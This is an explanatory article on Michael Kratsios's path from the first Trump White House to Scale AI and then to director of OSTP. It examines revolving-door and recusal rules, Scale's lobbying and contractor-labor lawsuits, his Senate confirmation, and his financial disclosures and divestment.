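# Michael Kratsios's move from Scale AI to director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy

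## From the first Trump White House to Scale AI, 2017–2024

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official and former business executive who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. In Donald Trump's first term, he was chief technology officer of the United States and, for the last six months, also the Pentagon's acting head of research. Between the two administrations, he was a managing director of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labels data for training AI models, evaluates models and sells AI systems to companies and governments. Its customers included the US military.

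Congress created OSTP in 1976 as part of the Executive Office of the President. It has a staff of about 150, and its influence comes mostly from advice. It helps draft executive orders and national strategies, proposes research priorities for the federal budget, and coordinates the agencies that spend the money. The Senate must confirm its director. The president usually also makes the director science adviser, and Kratsios's White House title of assistant to the president requires no Senate vote, as Braswell (2025) explained in *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate*. The chief technology officer (CTO) works inside OSTP and advises the president on technology policy, from AI and quantum computing to drones and rural broadband.

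The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts regulate, fund or buy from. One worry is that a departing official will go easy on a future employer, or later sell it contacts and inside knowledge. Another is that an incoming executive will favor the old firm, or just see policy the way its industry does. Federal rules limit whom former officials may contact, while incoming officials may have to sell assets and stay out of official matters that touch their finances or a recent employer, which is called recusal. Officials who negotiate for an outside job while still in office must also recuse themselves, a requirement that Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* groups with the post-employment limits.

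### The first term

Kratsios came to the White House from finance. He graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and from 2010 worked for companies of the investor and early Trump backer Peter Thiel. In his Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire for the 2025 nomination, he listed posts as chief compliance officer and then chief financial officer of Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, and as principal and chief of staff at Thiel Capital from 2014 to 2017.

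Kratsios joined OSTP in 2017 as deputy CTO. The office had no director, so he was its most senior official for about two years, until the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier became director in 2019, according to *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head* (Thomas, 2020). In August 2019 the Senate confirmed Kratsios as CTO and associate director of OSTP by unanimous consent.

The central AI policy of those years was the American AI Initiative, a 2019 executive order that made AI a priority for federal research. Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had also helped double federal research funding for AI and quantum technology, and had started a billion-dollar program of research institutes in the two fields. The administration told agencies to regulate AI lightly. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile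 from a group that tracks corporate influence on government, quotes the policy's warning against rules that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". A December 2020 order set principles for the government's own use of AI, and in January 2021 the White House opened a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate the work.

It is hard to measure how much of this was Kratsios's doing. The fullest account is his own, written for senators deciding whether to confirm him, and Congress passed the AI and quantum laws he listed, with support from both parties. But critics and admirers agree that his role was central. The Revolving Door Project holds him responsible for the American AI Initiative, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Names Acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering* (2020) credits him with it.

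That notice announced Kratsios's second job, as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering from July 10, 2020. He was in charge of the Pentagon's laboratories, its research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Thomas called this an unusual choice, since Kratsios was 33 and had never worked in defense, and reported that the post was part-time, with Kratsios staying on as CTO. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the department had wanted someone used to working with industry. Kratsios later put the budget at more than $60 billion. Thomas gave a figure above $100 billion for the department's whole research, development, test and evaluation portfolio, so the two figures probably cover different things.

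### What the law allowed after January 2021

Both jobs ended with the administration on January 20, 2021. By March Kratsios was working for Scale, which had signed a contract with the Department of Defense in 2020. Neither the questionnaire nor the Revolving Door Project's profile links him to that contract.

No general rule forbids a former Pentagon official to work for a defense contractor. The closest is a procurement rule that bars officials who were responsible for certain large contracts from taking pay from those contractors for a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012). Senior officials who took a personal and substantial part in an acquisition worth more than $10 million must also get a written ethics opinion before accepting money from a defense contractor within two years of leaving, according to *Senior Employee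 Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, a handout for departing officials from the DoD Standards of Conduct Office. Whether either rule applied to Kratsios depends on which contracts, if any, he handled in those six months.

The main limits are in section 207 of the federal criminal code, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. They restrict contact. A former official commits a crime by communicating with the government, or appearing before it, on someone else's behalf and with intent to influence it, in any of these situations:

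- At any time, about a particular matter involving specific parties (a contract or an investigation, say) in which the official took part personally and substantially.
- For two years, about such a matter if it was pending under the official's responsibility during the last year in office, even if a subordinate did all the work.
- For one year, if the official was senior, about any matter at all on which the former official wants action from a department where he or she served in that last year.

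A two-year version of the last ban applies to cabinet-level officials and the best-paid tier of White House staff. An associate director of OSTP ranks below that tier, so the one-year version very probably applied to Kratsios. It would have kept him from lobbying his old White House office or the Pentagon for Scale until January 20, 2022.

It is less clear how much of the Pentagon the restriction covered. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office treats the entire department as the former agency of a Senate-confirmed appointee. For other senior civilians, it generally excludes the Army, Navy, Air Force and several defense agencies unless the person worked in them. The Senate had confirmed Kratsios only as CTO, so as acting under secretary he did not fit clearly into either group. Under the narrower reading, he could have pitched to the Army from his first day at Scale.

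The lifetime ban is also narrower than it sounds. According to the handout, a procurement might not involve "specific parties" until the first bid arrives, so an official who helps design a program before any company has bid for it may be free to represent a bidder later. Much of the work of an official who dealt mostly with strategy and budgets falls outside the ban.

Section 1045 of the defense authorization act that Congress passed in 2017 also bars the most senior former Pentagon officials from lobbying the department for two years, though it has no penalty of its own. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) applies the two-year ban to all Senate-confirmed presidential appointees but does not address acting officials whom the Senate confirmed for a job elsewhere. If the ban covered Kratsios, it ran until January 2023. While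 it ran, he could still have bid in response to a public request, held technical discussions required by an existing contract, and talked to career executives, who are not covered officials, so long as section 207 allowed the contact.

On paper, the strictest limit was Trump's ethics pledge. *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Appointees*, a January 2017 executive order, required every political appointee to promise not to lobby his or her former agency for five years, which for Kratsios would have meant until January 2026. The ban never took effect for him because Trump's *Revocation of Executive Order 13770* canceled the order and released current and former appointees from the pledge at noon on January 20, 2021, when his term ended. The statutory limits stayed in force, since a president cannot revoke them.

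From March 2021, Kratsios could take Scale's salary, run its government business, advise colleagues on how the Pentagon buys technology, and sell to private customers. Section 207 does not restrict advice given inside a company, apart from narrow rules on trade talks and foreign governments, and section 1045 restricts such advice only when it is background work for certain lobbying contacts outside the Pentagon. None of these limits stopped him from talking to members of Congress on behalf of an American company, which matters because Congress writes the defense bill, Scale's main lobbying subject.

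### Scale's business and the job there

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. AI models learn from examples that people often have to prepare, for instance by outlining the pedestrians in a street photograph or judging which of two chatbot answers is better. Scale organizes that work. It recruits large numbers of independent contractors through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier, and has faced complaints about how it treats them. Its early customers included makers of self-driving cars. Demand later shifted to chatbots, and Scale's labeled data was used to develop ChatGPT. The company also tests finished models for weaknesses and builds AI applications for businesses and the military.

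Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, had put $100 million into Scale in 2019, so Kratsios was joining a company in which his former employer had a stake. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Scale had hired him as head of strategy. Kratsios told the newspaper that the job was to bring AI pilot projects to enterprises, according to Braswell. In the résumé he later gave the Senate Commerce Committee, he described a broader role, in which he led business strategy and global affairs and oversaw the enterprise and public-sector businesses, international expansion, and "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers". The second description matters more for the revolving-door question because it puts sales to government and relations with policymakers under the same executive. It is also in tension with his answer of "None" to a question about efforts to influence policy on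 the committee's questionnaire.

Kratsios also held positions outside Scale in these years. In 2022 he sat on the board of managers of Improbable's US defense business. He later joined the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and took a fellowship at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He also wrote articles urging tighter limits on Chinese technology. On a panel in December 2023, which Braswell quotes at length, he argued that the United States had to win the technology race with China and needed its best minds in government to do it.

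### Testimony, lobbying and federal contracts

On October 18, 2023, Kratsios testified before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee at a hearing on managing the risks of AI. The other witnesses were Elham Tabassi of NIST, the federal standards institute; the linguist Emily Bender; and Caleb Watney, who runs a think tank on innovation policy (House Science Committee, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, 2023). The title page of Kratsios's prepared statement lists his White House and Pentagon titles above his Scale AI title (Kratsios 2023, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

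Kratsios asked lawmakers to make sure that federal agencies implemented existing laws, to advance the responsible adoption of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Scale AI's Michael Kratsios* reported that he wanted regulation to be specific to a sector and a use, to follow the level of risk, and to be "rooted in high quality testing and evaluation". Most of this matches the first Trump administration's policy, so it would be unfair to treat it as a position adopted for an employer. The emphasis on testing is harder to separate from his employer, because Scale sold testing. Two months earlier, hackers at the DEF CON convention had used its platform to probe chatbots from several companies, and in February 2024 the Pentagon chose Scale to test and evaluate language models for military use. Kratsios may well have believed in testing on its merits, but a government that took his advice would have needed to buy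 more of what Scale offered.

Scale's lobbying spending rose from $340,000 in 2021 to $1.17 million in 2022, then fell to $860,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project. The four-year total was $3.23 million. The 2022 figure includes $120,000 for Ballard Partners, a firm with close ties to Trump. Cornerstone Government Affairs worked for Scale in 2023 and 2024, and the Halcrow Group did in 2023. Scale repeatedly lobbied for more AI programs in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets Pentagon policy.

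The group says the 2021 spending happened "under Kratsios's leadership", which overstates his position, since Wang was chief executive throughout. A company's total also doesn't show who did the lobbying. The profile names outside firms and mentions in-house lobbyists, but doesn't identify Kratsios as one of them. Knowing whether he registered wouldn't fully settle whether he lobbied, because an executive can meet officials occasionally without registering. The law generally requires registration only of people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying.

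Scale's federal work grew over the same period. In January 2022 it won a $250 million contract to give federal agencies access to its tools, the same month that Kratsios's one-year contact ban ended. The timing is weak evidence of a violation, because Scale was free to compete for government work throughout the ban, and the Revolving Door Project, which has a strong motive to look for a breach, does not accuse him of one. In May 2023 Scale signed a deal with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and became the first AI company to put a large language model, its Donovan system, on a classified network. The Pentagon's testing contract of February 2024 was for one year. In August 2024 Scale also agreed to work on research and evaluation with the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing advanced models.

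The date Kratsios left Scale is uncertain. Two of his answers in the Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire give January 17, 2024, but the job list and résumé give 2025. He also wrote in the questionnaire that he had spent the past four years at Scale and helped it reach a valuation of nearly $14 billion, which it did only in May 2024. The 2024 departure date is most likely an error for January 17, 2025, the last Friday before Trump's second inauguration.

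## Nomination and Senate confirmation, December 2024 to March 2025

After the November 2024 election, Kratsios worked on Trump's transition for some weeks while still employed at Scale, one of the government's AI suppliers. He could do both because the recusal rules for federal officials did not yet apply to him.

Trump announced on December 22 that he would nominate Kratsios to direct OSTP. According to FedScoop's *Trump sends Kratsios’s OSTP nomination to Senate*, the announcement also named several other technology officials who would work with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Kratsios left Scale in January, most likely on the 17th, and the White House sent his nomination to the Senate on January 22. The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on February 25 and later approved him 24 to 4. The full Senate confirmed him on March 25 by 74 to 25, as Axios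 reported.

### Letters of support

The Senate Commerce Committee's printed hearing record, *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), includes more than a dozen letters of support, none signed on behalf of Scale. Trade associations for semiconductors, software, wireless networks, drones, quantum technology and venture capital wrote or signed them. So did the president of Carnegie Mellon University and the two main associations of American research universities. One letter came from founders, investors and technologists, including Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator; Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the AI company Anthropic; and Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy US chief technology officer. Another came from right-of-center groups and individuals, including the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist.

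Some of the backers had recent ties to Kratsios. He had sat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation since 2023, and its executive director, Zach Graves, signed two of the letters. Kratsios was also a distinguished fellow at the Council on Competitiveness, a group that promotes American economic strength, according to the résumé he gave the Senate Commerce Committee. The council's president, Deborah Wince-Smith, joined a group letter and sent her own. Delian Asparouhov, who signed the founders' letter, was a partner at Founders Fund, which had invested in Scale.

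These ties reduce the value of a few endorsements, but they don't explain the breadth of the support. However, nearly all the signatories had an interest in good relations with the next OSTP director. Universities depend on federal research money, for example, and the drone industry depends on federal flight rules. The letters are good evidence that Kratsios was acceptable to industry and academia, but weaker evidence on whether he could be impartial toward the companies he would make policy about.

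### The hearing

Kratsios shared the hearing with Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission, so senators had to divide their time between the two men. Edward Markey of Massachusetts spent all of his on Meador. In his opening statement, Kratsios described his first-term work on AI and quantum technology and discussed the rivalry with China, but did not mention his nearly four years at Scale. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, who introduced him, credited him with helping Scale become one of the most valuable and respected private AI companies in the world.

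None of the first twelve senators to question the nominees asked Kratsios about Scale or about conflicts of interest. Republicans asked mostly about AI strategy, radio spectrum, chip manufacturing, quantum computing and China. Cuts to federal science were the main worry among Democrats, and four of them raised the subject with him:

- Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked about mass firings of scientists and engineers at the National Institutes of Health and at NIST. Kratsios replied that it was "natural and common sense and logical" for a new administration to evaluate its staff, and that the cuts were not aimed at science in particular.
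- Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked whether he would rule out a reported plan to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 66 percent. He deferred to the president and the White House budget office.
- Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him to speak up for the foundation. He promised to bring scientific advice to the budget discussions, an answer that Cantwell said "sounded more like a politician than a science guy".
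- Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked him to commit to funding research at the levels Congress had authorized. He said he would have to coordinate with the president and the budget office.

One exchange touched on Scale's business, though no one said so. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked how the United States could stay ahead of China in emerging technology. Kratsios said part of the answer was to use large language models for national-security missions at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and that it would be a shame to lead in the technology without fielding it "in support of the warfighter". Scale had been selling that kind of system to the Army since 2023. Many people with no stake in Scale hold the same view, so the answer isn't evidence of favoritism. But it gave Curtis an obvious opportunity to ask how Kratsios would handle a policy that could enrich his former employer.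 Curtis instead thanked him and moved on.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) contains 75 numbered follow-up questions from eight Democrats, with Kratsios's written replies. About a dozen concerned layoffs, hiring or cuts to research funding. Four, all from Cantwell, concerned Scale. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked how Kratsios would protect federal research from conflicts of interest among members of the administration, and Kratsios answered that he would uphold the guidelines and promote transparency. He replied to many of the questions on AI by saying that the coming AI Action Plan would address the subject. No Democrat asked in writing about his financial stake in Scale, which he had already promised to sell, or about the company's federal contracts.

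### Scale's contributors

Cantwell's four questions concerned Scale's independent contractors, whom the company calls contributors. She cited a 2023 Washington Post investigation that found that workers in the Philippines often earned less than the minimum wage and had payments delayed or canceled. She also cited American lawsuits, one of which claimed that workers had to view images of murders, fatal car crashes and assaults on children without proper safeguards. Several whistleblowers who had worked for Scale had complained to her office about wage theft and broken promises on pay.

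Cantwell asked Kratsios what he had done to make sure that these workers received fair pay, and how he had protected them from traumatic material. He answered both questions with the same sentence, saying he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with taskers, another name for contributors. She then asked how sending work to countries with weak labor protections fit with his calls for American leadership in AI. He repeated the sentence and added that he would encourage responsible supply-chain practices. Finally, she asked whether he would advocate for fair standards for AI workers, and he said he was committed to policies that protect workers. He did not respond to the whistleblower complaints, which Cantwell had mentioned only as background.

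His résumé is consistent with a narrow version of the denial, since it does not mention recruiting, paying or supervising contributors. But he also wrote in it that he led Scale's business strategy, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee in the questionnaire that his role required "overseeing complex operational and strategic decisions". Contributors' labor was a large part of what Scale sold. An executive in charge of strategy could have had nothing to do with pay disputes and still have known, or helped decide, how much the company relied on cheap labor abroad. Cantwell's question about the business model concerned strategy, and Kratsios did not answer it in his reply.

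Markey asked more broadly, without naming Scale, what plan Kratsios had to improve the working conditions, wages and benefits of AI data workers. Kratsios said that labor policy involved several agencies and that he looked forward to learning about current policies.

Kratsios was also a defendant in a lawsuit over these practices. He disclosed in the questionnaire that a proposed class action dated December 10, 2024 named him and a former employer, with claims under California labor law about the plaintiffs' status as independent contractors. The date and claims match *McKinney v. Scale AI*, which Steve McKinney, a former contributor, filed in San Francisco Superior Court twelve days before Trump announced the nomination. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, lists the defendants as Scale, the staffing firm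 HireArt and Scale's top executives, including then chief executive Alexandr Wang.

McKinney claimed that Scale had misclassified employees as independent contractors. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that the company allegedly advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny pay when a project ran past a time limit. King & Siegel add that the complaint described software that took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported on the day of the filing that workers allegedly had too little time to draft suitable responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

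California law presumes that a worker is an employee. To classify a worker as a contractor instead, a company must prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. A company whose usual business is labeling data would clearly struggle to meet the second condition for its data labelers.

Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, a period that includes all of Kratsios's time at the company. Scale did not admit liability, so the settlement does not establish whether the contributors were employees or whether Kratsios had any personal responsibility for how Scale treated them.

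In a later suit, workers on Scale's Outlier platform said the company had assigned them to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. A former employee filed another on May 9, 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale begun under President Biden, according to the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF. Kratsios had been in office for about six weeks by then. OSTP has no authority over labor investigations, and the timing alone is not evidence that he took part in the decision.

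### The answer "None"

The questionnaire also asked nominees to describe any activity in the past ten years intended to influence legislation, directly or indirectly, or to affect "the administration and execution of law or public policy". Kratsios answered "None", which seems inconsistent with the "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers" in his résumé.

The answer is wrong if the question is taken literally, even without counting his work at Scale. The ten years included his first-term White House job, which was to shape technology policy. They also included his work on the transition, his 2023 testimony to the House, and an article that year, "End The STA: Stop Helping China Steal", whose title calls for ending a science agreement with China. He listed the testimony and the article under other questions, so he was not hiding them. He most likely thought the question was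 about lobbying for clients, since it asks for the names of "clients represented".

Meador read the same question more broadly. His answer covered his work on legislation as a Senate aide, meetings with antitrust enforcers on behalf of people who alleged lawbreaking by others, and advice to a grocers' association on model legislation. The comparison is imperfect because Meador was a lawyer with clients to report, but he also included his Senate work, when he had no client.

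If Kratsios was thinking only of lobbying for clients, his answer to the badly worded question was incomplete but not false. The answer could also be consistent with the résumé for other reasons. The "engagements" may have been sales meetings with government customers, or meetings with foreign governments as Scale expanded abroad. Or Kratsios may have supervised colleagues who dealt with policymakers while he stayed out of the conversations himself.

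These readings are open to doubt because people who only buy software for a government are not usually called policymakers, and the question covered indirect influence, which could include supervising others. A list of the meetings and what Scale wanted from each would have resolved most of the doubt. The Democrats did not ask for one or mention the answer in their 75 written questions.

### The votes

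The committee had 15 Republicans and 13 Democrats, so at least nine Democrats must have voted for Kratsios there. In the full Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, at least 21 of his 74 votes came from Democrats or the independents who caucus with them, none of whom treated his time at Scale as disqualifying.

Hagerty made the most detailed case for confirming Kratsios at the hearing. As ambassador to Japan, he had worked with Kratsios on 5G networks. He said Kratsios had seen the potential of AI nearly a decade earlier. He also praised Kratsios's research outside government on state and local purchases of banned Chinese technology and on the risks of Chinese-made cranes in American ports. Eric Schmitt of Missouri called Kratsios highly qualified.

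The 25 no votes are harder to explain. In 2019 the Senate had confirmed Kratsios as chief technology officer without recorded opposition. By 2025 he had worked for Scale, and the administration he was joining was dismissing scientists and considering deep cuts to research. Democrats asked about the cuts far more often than about Scale. This suggests that the cuts lost him more votes than Scale did, but the evidence is not conclusive, because senators often press a nominee hard and then vote to confirm.

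## Financial disclosures, divestment and recusal, 2025–2026

The senators who questioned Kratsios left his stake in Scale to ethics officials in the executive branch. Those officials follow much the same procedure for every nominee who needs Senate confirmation:

1. The nominee lists income, assets, debts and outside positions on Form 278e, a public report that gives most values as ranges.
2. Ethics officials at the nominee's future agency and at the US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) look for conflicts with the job. The nominee then signs an ethics agreement, which is a letter promising to sell certain assets, resign from positions and stay out of certain matters.
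3. The official sells the assets, usually within 90 days of confirmation. OGE may issue a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the capital-gains tax if the official moves the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days.
4. The official certifies that he or she has complied with the agreement, also within 90 days of confirmation. Later trades go on Form 278-T, and a new Form 278e is due every year.

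Kratsios told the Senate Commerce Committee that he held Scale equity and options, bitcoin and ether, and would divest them all if confirmed, "per my ethics agreement". He also promised to follow the agreement's recusal terms but did not say what they were. They were probably worded like those in the ethics agreement of Ethan Klein, another former Scale employee, whom Trump nominated in 2025 to Kratsios's old post of chief technology officer. The Office of Government Ethics (2025) published Klein's agreement, which relies on two standard rules.

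### The two recusal rules

Section 208 of title 18, a criminal law, bars an official from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect his or her own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A particular matter focuses on specific parties or a discrete class of them, such as a Pentagon contract with Scale or a regulation aimed at data-labeling companies.

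A federal ethics regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, covers officials' relationships, including those with former employers. For one year after leaving an employer, an official normally stays out of any particular matter in which that employer is a party or represents one. The rule would cover a contract with Scale but not a regulation on data labeling, which has no specific parties. Ethics officials can authorize someone to take part despite the rule.

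Kratsios left Scale in January 2025, so the former-employer rule covered the company until January 2026. During that year he would have needed permission to work on a Scale contract, but not to advise the president that agencies should buy more AI or test it more thoroughly, even though Scale sold both AI systems and testing.

While Kratsios still owned Scale equity, section 208 could also have required him to recuse himself from a measure aimed at a small group of AI companies. After he sold the equity, section 208 no longer required him to stay out of matters involving Scale. Neither rule stops an official who has sold a stake from writing broad policy such as the AI Action Plan, because a strategy for the whole economy generally isn't a particular matter and the official no longer has a financial interest in the company.

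One practical argument for rules this narrow is that the government hires former AI executives for their experience and could not use it if they had to stay out of all AI policy. The rules do little, however, about loyalty to old colleagues or a belief that what is good for one's old industry is good for the country. The regulation tells officials to consider stepping aside whenever a reasonable person would question their impartiality, but it leaves that judgment largely to them and their ethics offices.

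Trump's 2017 ethics pledge kept appointees out of specific-party matters involving a former employer for two years from their appointment. The same pledge in 2025 would have extended Kratsios's Scale recusal into 2027. However, Trump revoked President Biden's version of the pledge on January 20, 2025. Klein's agreement, dated four months later, has no pledge clause, which suggests that no replacement was in force.

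### What Kratsios owned

ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* reproduces the figures from the financial report Kratsios filed as a nominee. He reported $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale, $87,500 for advising the investment firm Dunes Point Capital, $20,000 from his Stanford fellowship and $2,000 from an advisory board at the University of Oklahoma.

Kratsios still had to sell Scale equity worth $2–10 million, much more than a year's pay. He held vested stock options and Class B common shares, each worth $1–5 million. He also reported $1–5 million in capital gains on Scale shares, presumably because he had already sold some. The $2–10 million excludes these gains because they were income he had already received.

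Kratsios forfeited his unvested options when he left Scale, but had seven years to exercise the vested ones. If he had not been required to sell, he could have kept a direct financial interest in the company's success throughout Trump's second term.

Kratsios also had to address cryptocurrency and the interests of his spouse, who worked for the crypto exchange Coinbase and held its stock and unvested stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. Section 208 treated these interests as his own. He did not mention Coinbase in his answers to the Senate committee's questions about conflicts of interest, but disclosed the job and the stock on Form 278e.

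The next full picture of his finances came from Kratsios (2026), in *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, which he signed on June 10, 2026. It covers calendar year 2025. An OSTP ethics official approved it the next day, and OGE certified it on July 10. The main changes were:

| Holding | Nominee filing, early 2025 | Annual report, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale vested options | $1–5 million | Not listed |
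| Scale Class B shares | $1–5 million | Not listed |
| Bitcoin | $100,000–250,000 | Not listed |
| Ether | $15,000–50,000 | Not listed |
| Spouse's Coinbase stock | $15,000–50,000 | Not listed |
| Spouse's unvested Coinbase stock units | $15,000–50,000 | Not listed |
| Largest cash account | $1–5 million | $5–25 million |
| S&P 500 index fund | Not listed | $1–5 million |

Filers must list on Form 278e any employment asset worth more than $1,000 at the end of the reporting period. The report is therefore good evidence that Kratsios no longer owned Scale equity on December 31, 2025. He still had a retirement account and a health savings account through Scale, but the company had stopped paying into them, and the retirement money was in a diversified fund.

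Kratsios's spouse still worked for Coinbase. In Klein's agreement, the impartiality rule covers a spouse's employer for as long as the spouse works there. If Kratsios's agreement has a similar clause, he has to stay out of specific-party matters involving Coinbase even though the stock has been divested.

The reported ranges are too wide to work out from the growth in the cash account how much Kratsios received for his Scale stake. The balance could have risen by as little as one dollar, from $5 million, or by as much as about $24 million. Including the new index fund raises the minimum increase only to about $1 million, and some of that could have come from rent, interest, salary or the sale of the cryptocurrency. The figures are consistent with a sale price anywhere from the stake's lowest reported value to well above its highest.

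### When he left Scale

Kratsios had given the Senate two different years, 2024 and 2025, for his departure from Scale, and his ethics filings give a third, 2021. His nominee filing lists the departure as January 2025 in the list of positions but as January 17, 2021, in the section on employment agreements. He repeated both dates in his 2026 report.

The 2021 date cannot be right because it comes before he joined the company. The 2026 report also lists $21,953 in salary or bonus from Scale for 2025, which fits a departure in January 2025 and is hard to reconcile with one in January 2024. The year matters because the one-year recusal starts the day an official leaves the company. If Kratsios had left in January 2024, the recusal period would have ended before he returned to government.

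### The Scale sale and the Meta deal

The date Kratsios sold his Scale equity is unknown. It is not in the nominee filing, the 2026 report or ProPublica's list of his trades. The listed trades, which run from February 2025 to March 2026, are all in funds. The largest was a purchase of $1–5 million in an S&P 500 index fund on August 18, 2025.

The missing sale may reflect a gap in the collection. *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties Between Trump Officials* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026) describes the collection as nearly 3,200 records on more than 1,500 appointees, but it is not necessarily complete. ProPublica's list also has no sale of the Coinbase stock, which disappeared from the family's holdings in the same period. A missing transaction report covering several divestments could explain both absences.

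Kratsios's annual report doesn't show a sale of his Scale equity. He entered "None" under transactions, although ProPublica lists dozens of fund trades in 2025, so he had presumably already reported those on Form 278-T. Filers must also list any asset that produced more than $200 of income during the year, which would normally include the gain on a profitable sale. Kratsios reported no such income from Scale equity. OGE certified the report anyway, and there may be a routine explanation, but the report doesn't include one.

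The Office of Government Ethics lists two certificates of divestiture for Kratsios, both with 2025 numbers, but its index doesn't show the assets or the exact dates. The office stated in an agreement with another nominee that a certificate is effective only if the official obtains it before the sale. If one of Kratsios's certificates covered Scale, he must have sold at least part of the stake after receiving it, but that could have been at almost any point in the year.

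Nothing connects Kratsios's August index-fund purchase to the Scale sale, so the purchase can't be used to date the sale. He may have been reinvesting the Scale money within the 60 days that the tax rule allows, but he already had at least $1 million in the bank before the sale and could have used that money instead.

Under the usual 90-day deadline, Kratsios would have had until June 23, 2025 to sell. Even if his agreement set that deadline, he may not have met it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, missed his deadline, and OGE gave him until December 15 to finish selling his assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Given Extension to Divest After Missing Ethics Deadline* (2025).

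The date matters because Scale's value roughly doubled that June. *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025) reported on June 8 that the two companies were negotiating. Scale announced the deal four days later. Meta would take 49 percent of Scale and hire its chief executive, Wang, to work on superintelligence (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Axios (2025) put the price at around $15 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put it at $14.35 billion and said the deal valued the company at over $29 billion. Investors had valued Scale at nearly $14 billion in May 2024.

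Scale was a private company, so its shares had no daily market price. Someone who sold in April 2025 would have had to find a buyer or make an arrangement with the company, at a price that was probably based largely on the older valuation. After the report of June 8, a well-informed buyer would have paid more. According to Wilson Sonsini, those who still held shares or vested equity when Scale distributed Meta's money would receive cash and keep their equity. An official in that position would have had to dispose of the remaining equity separately.

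If the $2–10 million in the nominee filing reflected the $14 billion valuation, the same stake would have been worth roughly $4–21 million at $29 billion. The actual difference would depend on the terms of the options and how Kratsios valued his shares, neither of which is clear from the filings.

Without a sale date, it is unclear whether Kratsios missed a large gain by selling his Scale stake early or profited by selling it late. A late sale would mean that he owned part of Scale while his office worked on national AI policy, and perhaps while Meta was negotiating with the company. That would not by itself have broken any rule, provided that he met his deadline and stayed out of matters covered by section 208.

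### Two colleagues: Klein and Sacks

ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein* lists Klein as an intern at Scale from April 2021 to January 2025, dates that almost match Kratsios's time there. His ethics agreement has no section on selling assets. It bars him from specific-party matters involving Scale for one year after he resigned, and applies the same limit to Stanford and the investment bank Lazard.

His spouse worked for Maxar, a satellite company. The agreement bars him from specific-party matters involving Maxar while his spouse works there, and the company agreed not to pay his spouse in equity. Like Kratsios, Klein could work on general AI policy from his first day.

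Sacks, the White House AI adviser, sold many assets but kept others under waivers. Section 208 allows a waiver when the government decides that an interest is too small to be likely to affect an official's integrity. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 Sacks and his venture firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings, including at least $85 million of his own. He still had shares in the crypto companies BitGo and Lightning Labs, worth about 2.5 and 1.1 percent of his total assets. In June, Axios reported that he was also giving up holdings in large AI companies, including xAI and Meta.

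Kratsios promised to sell all of his Scale assets, whereas Sacks was allowed to keep some of his holdings. But the public knows more about the reasoning in Sacks's case, because the White House released memos describing what he had sold and what he could keep.

### OGE's inspection of OSTP

The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) covers OSTP from January 2024 through July 2025. OSTP's two full-time ethics officials oversaw seven public financial disclosure reports and 128 confidential ones, which less senior staff file and the public cannot see.

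The inspectors found serious delays in 2024. In their sample of confidential reports, 8 of 25 new employees and 9 of 27 existing ones had filed late. OSTP had failed to collect six of those late reports for nine to thirteen months. Two of the new employees who filed late had conflicts with their duties that it should have addressed.

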